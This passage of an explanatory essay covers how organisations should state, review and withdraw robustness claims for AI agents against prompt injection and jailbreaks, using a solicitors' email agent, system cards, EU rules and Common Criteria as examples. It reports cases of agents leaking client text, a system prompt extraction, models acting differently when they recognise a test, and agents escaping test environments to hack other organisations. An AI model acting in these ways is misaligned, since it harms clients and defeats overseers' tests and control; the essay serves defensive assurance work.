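This sounds much less reassuring, but a reader can do several things with it.

A client can compare the claim with the evidence. The testers succeeded in 2 of 150 cases. If their methods worked in more than about 4% of such cases, the chance of two or fewer successes would be less than 5%. The tests therefore support the claim for those methods, but 4% is only slightly below the claimed 5%, and the claim also covers every other attacker within the limits, including cleverer ones.

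The firm's partners can estimate the consequences. If 30 outsiders a year each attack one case, a rate of 5% means 1.5 disclosures a year. At 12%, the rate for attackers who send 200 emails, it means 3.6. Even one may be too many for a firm of solicitors, so the partners might decide that a person must approve each reply that draws on a client file. They would not have made that decision if they had been told only that the system was "resistant".

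Another firm can see whether the result applies to its own agent. If that agent can forward email to any address, its settings are different and the firm needs its own tests.

An outside researcher could refute the claim by getting the agent to reveal text in 20 out of 150 comparable cases while staying within the limits. If the true rate were 5% or less, such a result would occur less than once in a thousand tests of that size. A single success wouldn't refute the claim, since the claim allows for some. Successes that each took 200 emails wouldn't refute it either, however many there were, because they fall outside the limits, although the firm should worry about those too.

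### What system cards state and leave out

The developers of the most advanced models publish much of this information in system cards, the long documents released with new models. The next table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed for some of the fields about several 2026 models.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System and settings | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards | Scores given for older models may come from later versions |
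| Protected property | No universal jailbreak for hacking (Fable 5); no critical-severity jailbreak (Fable 5.1) | No universal jailbreak for hacking (GPT-5.6); agents don't follow hidden instructions (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Permissions | Contestants couldn't connect their own software (Fable 5) | UK testers saw the policy, the monitor's reasoning and each filter's decisions (GPT-5.6) |
| Tests and their effort | About 1,000 hours, mostly on a different model with similar safeguards (Fable 5) | Over 700,000 GPU hours (GPT-5.6); up to 15 attempts per attack (GPT-6 Astra) |

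Anthropic covers the first field well. Its card of 1 September 2026 again separates Fable, which is open to everybody, from Mythos, which only vetted applicants can access directly. All customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through Claude Security. One model therefore reaches the public in at least three ways, each with different attackers, and anyone making a robustness claim has to say which way it covers.

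The card's summary also includes a drawback that developers can easily leave out, which is that Fable 5.1's filters, like Fable 5's, block some harmless work to leave a safety margin. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. All users can have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the filters aren't meant to prevent that. Someone told only that the safeguards "block hacking" would misunderstand what they are meant to prevent.

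The summary's statement about attacks is much less useful. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". That sentence gives the result of a search but not who searched, for how long or with what access, and it doesn't commit the company to anything that later evidence could contradict. The June card for Fable 5 was better in this respect because it forecast that top experts would need several days to find a universal jailbreak, and finding one in a day would have contradicted that.

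OpenAI's disclosures are particularly good on permissions and separate routes of attack. The GPT-6 Astra results given earlier list attacks by users who try to override the developer's instructions separately from attacks by outsiders who hide instructions in what the agent reads. A company that runs an email agent can ignore the first figure, since its attackers aren't users. But it can't copy the second into its own record, because its agent has different tools and different rules about sending email.

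A reader also has to collect the fields from different places. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Anthropic's November card section by section. The card covers hacking in section 3, safeguards against harmful requests in section 4, and prompt injection against agents in section 5.2. That order suits someone judging the model in general, but someone deploying an agent needs the assumptions for one system on one page.

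The November card also lacks some of the evidence needed to support the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated tests of its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the results for 43% of the test transcripts indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, and cheema argues that readers therefore don't know how far to discount the other results.

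These were general tests of behaviour rather than attempts to jailbreak the model, so they don't show that its resistance to attack is overstated. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 43%, because nobody outside the company could have raised the question if it hadn't.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

A fraudster who read the solicitors' record would learn that the limit of 20 emails is easy to get round, which events the firm watches for, and what it never tested. A developer with millions of users might reasonably refuse to publish a record like this.

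Some of the information is hard to keep secret anyway. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a well-known hacker extracted the instructions behind Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and published them little more than two hours after the model became available. The text had 953,659 characters, about 30 times as many as the system prompt Anthropic itself published the same day.

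The two texts may belong to different products, and about 330,000 characters of the longer one just describe tools. Still, any robustness claim that assumed those instructions were secret was out of date by the end of launch day. The case is weaker evidence about other secrets, such as a filter's weights, which the model never reads. A model has to read its instructions to follow them, so a user may be able to get it to repeat them.

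Secrecy also slows honest testers. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the nine image defences mentioned earlier as attacking them. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues want researchers to publish their code. Their advice suits research prototypes, which protect nobody yet. Publishing the code of a system in use would also help criminals find flaws faster, and the owner may need weeks to fix them.

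Some entries in a record would help an attacker more than others. The firm reveals little by publishing the permissions it assumed, because an outsider already knows how many emails they can send and whether they see the replies. Publishing the version, the protected property, the number of cases and the dates also reveals little. The emails that succeeded, the exact alarm rules and any unrepaired weaknesses are far more useful to attackers than to clients, so the firm can keep those in a full record for trusted reviewers.

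AISI recommends this kind of arrangement. It says developers needn't share commercially sensitive details with everyone involved, but should consider showing their full justification to relevant outsiders for criticism and publishing a redacted version.

The way the firm removes an entry matters. If it deletes the row about the number of tries, clients will think that no such assumption exists. It could instead publish this:

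*One assumption about the attacker's effort has weak evidence. Details withheld until 31 January 2027. An outside security company reviewed the full entry on 20 November 2026.*

Fraudsters learn from this only that a weakness exists, which most of them already assume, while clients learn that the 5% depends on something doubtful and can ask when the firm will fix it. The end date makes it harder for the firm to keep citing security to hide an embarrassing result. The firm should also include enough detail in the public version for readers to tell which attackers the claim covers, because otherwise the claim is as vague as "resistant to prompt injection".

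This arrangement has its own weaknesses. The public has to trust the reviewers, whom the developer may have chosen and paid, and each additional copy of the full record increases the risk of a leak. Reviewers may also lose access, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A published review should therefore state what the reviewers could see, what they disagreed with and which version they examined, because a review of version 3.1 is little help to a client whose solicitor now uses version 3.2.

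### Do such records become paperwork?

Feakins and colleagues warned that a safety case can turn into "paper safety", and the same can happen to an assumption record. An employee might copy last year's entries, change the date and file the document where nobody will read it. This may be worse than having no record, because a manager who sees a completed form may feel safe.

A complete record is not itself evidence of robustness. The solicitors could fill in every field honestly and still have an agent that reveals client files to a clever attacker. Carlini and colleagues give a similar warning about their own checklist, whose first item is "Do not mindlessly follow this list". They warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy all the items, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not meet them all.

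A record stays useful when it is connected to decisions. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses the same problem for developers of advanced models, who need to know what a red team's results mean for releasing a model. It introduces the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which links those results to an estimate of risk and a promise to act on that estimate.

A small firm can skip the estimate and instead attach an action to each observation. For example, if the logs show more than 20 similar emails, the head of IT switches off automatic replies the same day. If an update lets the agent forward email, forwarding stays off until testers have tried it. An entry can be removed if no observation would change what anyone does.

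A short record is also more likely to stay accurate. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes AISI's accompanying template as "lightweight", and the solicitors' two tables would fit on a couple of pages. Software can keep some entries up to date by comparing the model's version name with the one in the record every morning, searching outgoing emails for filter scores, and counting similar messages from different addresses. People then have more time for the entries that need judgement, such as whether $5,000 is still a sensible guess at an attacker's budget.

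The firm can also test whether anybody uses the record. Somebody could change the version name on a test copy of the agent without warning and see how long the head of IT takes to hear about it. If it takes a month, nobody is doing the weekly check.

Keeping a full record still takes work, and for some systems it isn't worth it. An assistant that suggests titles for internal memos, reads nothing from outsiders and can't send anything has few attackers, and an attack could do little harm. Its record could be a date and two sentences stating that only staff can reach it and that the firm hasn't tested it against attack. Those sentences become important if somebody connects the assistant to the firm's inbox, because text from outsiders could then reach it.

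## When should a robustness claim be withdrawn or tested again?

The solicitors tested their email agent in November 2026 and wrote down what would show each assumption to be false. They also need to decide when to look at the claim again if nothing seems to have happened. They could review it on fixed dates, after certain events, or whenever a regular measurement changes.

| Review | What it catches | What it misses |
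|---|---|---|
| By date | Gradual changes that nobody noticed, such as better public attacks | Anything that happens between reviews, until the next one |
| By event | Known changes, such as a new tool, an announced update or a published jailbreak | Silent updates, private jailbreaks, and small changes that add up |
| By continuous measurement | Silent changes that affect the thing measured | Everything else, such as a new kind of attack |

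If a change comes at a random time between reviews, the firm relies on an outdated claim for half the interval on average, which is three months if it reviews the claim every six months. Reviews triggered by an event can happen much sooner after a change, but somebody has to notice the event, and the lettings agency never heard about its silent update.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US Department of Defense, calls for "periodic or event-driven revalidation" and says any declaration of assurance must depend on continued work to maintain it. A claim would then lapse when that work stops, even if nobody has found a fault. This is a sensible default, because the absence of known faults is weak evidence of robustness once a firm has stopped looking for them.

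### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice uses all three kinds of review. According to the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, developers who sign the Code write a Model Report before they release one of the most advanced models. They give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The report must justify the developer's view that the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires it to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its justification fails if a universal jailbreak stays usable for more than a week.

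Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- Further training, new tools or more computing per answer have changed what the model can do.
- People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
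- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have greatly improved.

A developer may therefore have to revise its report because of an incident with a competitor's model, or because somebody has published a much better attack. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which is vaguer than the one month promised in the misuse safety case.

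Developers also have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They may skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model for every risk they have identified. The exception for unchanged models is a weak point because attackers can improve while a model stays the same. The developer would still have to update the report if it learned of a better attack, but it would have no deadline for looking for one. The six-month rule also stops applying once a model is no longer among the developer's most capable, even though many customers may still use it.

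Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at "trigger points" that the developer chooses. These tests can be automatic and needn't meet the Code's full standards. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research organisation METR, illustrates how a hypothetical developer might comply. The developer runs lighter tests each time the effective compute used for training doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives more teams access to the model or gives the model new tools. The new-tool trigger would also suit the solicitors, who feared a new tool most.

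The Code doesn't bind the solicitors, however, because it is voluntary and covers companies that provide the most advanced models rather than firms that build systems on them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but may show its compliance in another way.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It first used these powers in October, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules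 face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The inquiry concerns agents that escaped during tests, not outdated reports, so it gives developers little guidance on how quickly they have to update a report.

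### Certificates for security products

Common Criteria is an international scheme under which independent laboratories test security products such as smart cards and payment terminals. A certificate covers one version in one configuration. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 doesn't apply to version 1.0.1.

The public report supporting a European certificate contains much of what the solicitors put in their record. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires the report to give the version of each component, the test settings, and the assumptions about how and where people will use the product. The report must also describe threats the product doesn't counter, if buyers may need to know about them.

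Common Criteria certificates used to have no end date, so buyers couldn't tell whether an old one was still meaningful. *Certificate validity* (2021), a short rule from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), describes a default life of five years. The board presents this as an administrative limit for keeping lists and archives in order. It holds that a certificate is "technically valid" only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop. PSA Certified, a different scheme, sets no end date. It warns that confidence in a certificate diminishes with time and recommends that holders consider renewing every year.

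What happens after a change depends on whether the product or the attackers have changed. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out three procedures.

| What has changed | Procedure | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The product, with little or no effect on its security claims | Maintenance: the old certificate also covers the new version | Mostly the developer, who analyses the effects of the change |
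| The product, with a major effect | Re-evaluation: a successful product gets a new certificate | An independent laboratory, which reuses old results where they still apply |
| Only the attackers' methods | Re-assessment: the laboratory repeats the search for weaknesses | The laboratory that did the original tests |

Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original tests. Re-assessment does, but it keeps the original threat model. It can show that a product no longer resists the attackers the certificate describes, but it doesn't test the product against kinds of attacker the certificate left out.

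Under the international rules, a certificate keeps its original end date after a failed re-assessment if the holder agrees to publish the lower level of resistance that the product reached. If the holder refuses, the certificate moves to an archive of certificates that are no longer valid. Japan's procedure, as described by IPA, also keeps the end date after a published failure. Under the stricter European rule, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Withdrawal is better for buyers, who may see the certificate but never read the report that contradicts it.

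### Models that change every month

If a developer updates a model monthly, a five-year certificate covers only the first of 60 versions, unless the later ones go through maintenance or re-evaluation. Maintenance works when the developer can show that a change barely affects security. With ordinary software, the developer can often point to parts of the program that the change didn't touch. But further training may alter every weight in a language model, leaving no untouched part whose old results still apply.

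The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. CCDB warns that changing even a very small part of an ordinary product can have far-reaching effects on assurance. According to atsec's *A multi level model for common criteria certificate maintenance*, extreme cases are easy to classify, but those in between can be very difficult. Under the European rules, a change is major if it *may* harm the assurance expressed by the certificate. Most updates to a language model would probably meet that definition, since ten harmless training examples were enough to weaken refusals in the experiment described earlier.

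Repairs are an even bigger problem, because the European Commission lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires re-evaluation. The hypothetical developer in the misuse safety case retrains its filters every day to block new jailbreaks. Under this rule, it would have to either get a new evaluation every day or leave known jailbreaks unblocked to keep its certificate.

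Common Criteria suits the parts of an AI system that change slowly. For example, the solicitors' mail server enforces the rule that the agent can reply only to the sender, and a laboratory could test that rule much as it tests a smart card. The claim about the model should expire much sooner, but it would still help to tie each result to an exact version and to treat changes in the product separately from changes in the attackers, as Common Criteria does.

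### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which link the claims in a safety case to measured indicators. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, proposing that software should update the safety case after each round of design or testing, a separate body should check it, and a registry should keep the approved versions.

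The solicitors could use the count of similar emails in the log to check whether the assumed limit of 20 tries still holds. When the count passes 20, software marks the assumption as false and every claim that depends on it as doubtful. A person then decides what to do. This way, nobody at the firm has to remember, months later, which claims depended on the limit.

These indicators share some of the difficulties that Lee and colleagues describe for AI safety cases in general. People discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and nobody can set up an indicator for a danger they haven't thought of. Many AI tests also lack a fixed right answer, so an update to the model that judges the replies can change the indicator even if the system being tested stays the same. System owners often can't control updates to the model inside their system, and an update may lead the software to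 mark many claims as doubtful at once without showing which have failed.

False alarms also make the approach harder to use on a large scale. Suppose a developer checks 200 indicators every day, and each raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks, for a total of 73 false alarms a year. If two experts each spend a day investigating every alarm, they spend 146 working days a year between them on false alarms, and they may start to ignore the alarms.

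A stricter alarm rule reduces this waste but takes longer to detect real changes. The table compares four rules for the lettings agency's weekly test of 100 attempts, where the same update raises the success rate from 1% to 3%.

| Alarm when testers see | False alarms a year before the update | Average number of weekly tests to notice the update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more successes | 4.1 | 1.7 |
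| 4 or more successes | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 or more successes | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 or more, and again in an immediate repeat | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The last rule is nearly as quick as the second, gives about a third as many false alarms, and adds only about four tests a year when nothing is wrong. A firm should therefore repeat a cheap test before paying for an expensive one, unless waiting even a day could cause serious harm.

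### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders who find a jailbreak can tell a developer that its robustness claim is false, if they have somewhere to report it. The EU Code lists bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, among the ways to monitor a model after release. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many developers offer no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks.

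As of August 2026, they found, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons, including biological weapons, both required researchers to apply for a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic had a more open channel for Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks related to hacking. It paid nothing, but anyone could use it without signing such an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

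Poor reporting channels also make the absence of reports less informative. If a developer says that nobody has reported a universal jailbreak, the reason may be that people had nowhere to report one. When an attack works on several companies' models, a broad non-disclosure agreement may prevent someone who reports it to one developer from telling the others, who then keep making robustness claims that are already false.

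Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept a limited period of secrecy while the developer works on a repair, as is common for flaws in ordinary software. They want agreements that let researchers describe their findings in general terms afterwards, and warn governments and other affected developers. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing such problems takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few examples. Even if Google is right about repairs, a developer can withdraw a false claim on the day it confirms the report.

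Under the Code, a developer that gives independent evaluators access may not block their publications for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially increase the danger. This rule may not help someone who finds a jailbreak without having been given access. One proposal is for an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, and tell every affected developer at once. CERT/CC has coordinated reports about ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends it reports about AI.

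Developers may have a legal reason to avoid reports, because a written record of a danger could help somebody sue them later. For serious incidents, the Code tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

### Keep, narrow, retest or withdraw

After a change, a firm needs to find out which of its claims the change affects. In Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, the remedy is to attach assumptions to the claims and evidence that they support. With such links in place, the firm can follow three steps:

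1. Identify the assumption that the change affects.
2. Find every claim that rests on it, including claims in contracts and advertisements.
3. Decide what to do with each claim, using the table below.

| Decision | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Keep | The claim doesn't rest on the affected assumption, or the change only takes options away from attackers |
| Narrow | The old evidence still supports a smaller claim |
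| Retest | The claim may still be true, but the old evidence doesn't apply |
| Withdraw | Evidence shows that the claim is false, or nobody will pay for the test it needs |

Suppose the company that hosts the solicitors' model gives 30 days' notice that it will replace the 14 September version. The replacement would affect the assumption that the hosted model is the one the testers attacked. The firm finds four claims about its agent.

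| Claim | Does it rest on the model version? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can send email only to the person who wrote to it | No, the mail server enforces this | Keep |
| "Testers obtained another client's text in 2 of 150 cases" | Yes | Narrow, by adding the version and the test dates |
| Attackers succeed in at most 5% of cases within 20 emails | Yes | Retest before the switch |
| Attackers succeed in at most 20% of cases within 200 emails | Yes | Withdraw, because the partners won't pay to repeat the longer attack |

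The testers start by resending the emails that fooled the old model. If several of them work, the firm learns within an hour that the new model is vulnerable too. If none works, the firm has learned little, because the attackers had adapted those emails to the old model. The testers therefore repeat the full test and succeed in 6 of 150 cases.

That is 4%, below the claimed 5%, but the result is too weak to support the claim. If the true rate were 5%, the testers would see six or fewer successes more than a third of the time, and a slightly higher rate could easily produce the same result. The firm withdraws the 5% claim and replaces it with "at most 8%". A rate of 8% or more would produce six or fewer successes less than 5% of the time, so the test supports the new figure for the methods the testers used.

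If the new model had arrived before the test was finished, the old claim should have lapsed that day, because the firm would otherwise have been making a promise about a model that nobody had attacked. Dykstra recommends reducing an agent's authority as the evidence for it weakens. The solicitors could follow this advice by withdrawing the claim but keeping the system running, with staff approving every reply until the results come in.

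Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time an organisation takes to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies. The unannounced change of version name suggested earlier would show how long the solicitors take. If they take six weeks, 30 days' notice from the model's developer would not help them.

### What does a retest cost?

A full test costs $13,000, including $5,000 for computing and the rest for the solicitors' two testers at $100 an hour. Repeating it after every monthly update would cost $156,000 a year, which may be more than the agent saves.

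A simple formula helps to choose an interval for reviews by date. Let $C$ be the cost of a retest, $\lambda$ the number of unnoticed changes a year that make the claim false, and $H$ the yearly cost of relying on a false claim. If the firm retests every $T$ years, it pays $C/T$ a year for tests. Each bad change goes unnoticed for $T/2$ years on average, so the yearly total is about

$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{\lambda H T}{2},$$

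which is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda H}}.$$

If one such change happens each year and a false claim costs the firm $200,000 a year, the best interval is a little over four months. If cheap weekly checks immediately catch three out of four bad changes, $\lambda$ falls to 0.25 and the best interval doubles to nearly nine months. The savings on full tests may therefore cover the cost of the weekly checks.

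The formula assumes that a retest always finds the problem and that harm builds up steadily. It is unsuitable when one failure could be catastrophic, and its accuracy depends on the guesses for $\lambda$ and $H$. But the square root reduces the effect of errors in those guesses. If the firm's guess for $H$ is four times too high, it will test only twice as often as it should.

Firms that use the same model could also share some of the cost. If a thousand of them each spent $13,000 on testing after an update, the total would be $13 million, much of it spent on similar attacks. The model's developer could test a few common set-ups before each update and publish the results, including what the attackers were allowed to do and how much effort they made. The solicitors would still have to test their own filter, file access and email rules, but they could start with the attacks that had worked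 best against the new model.
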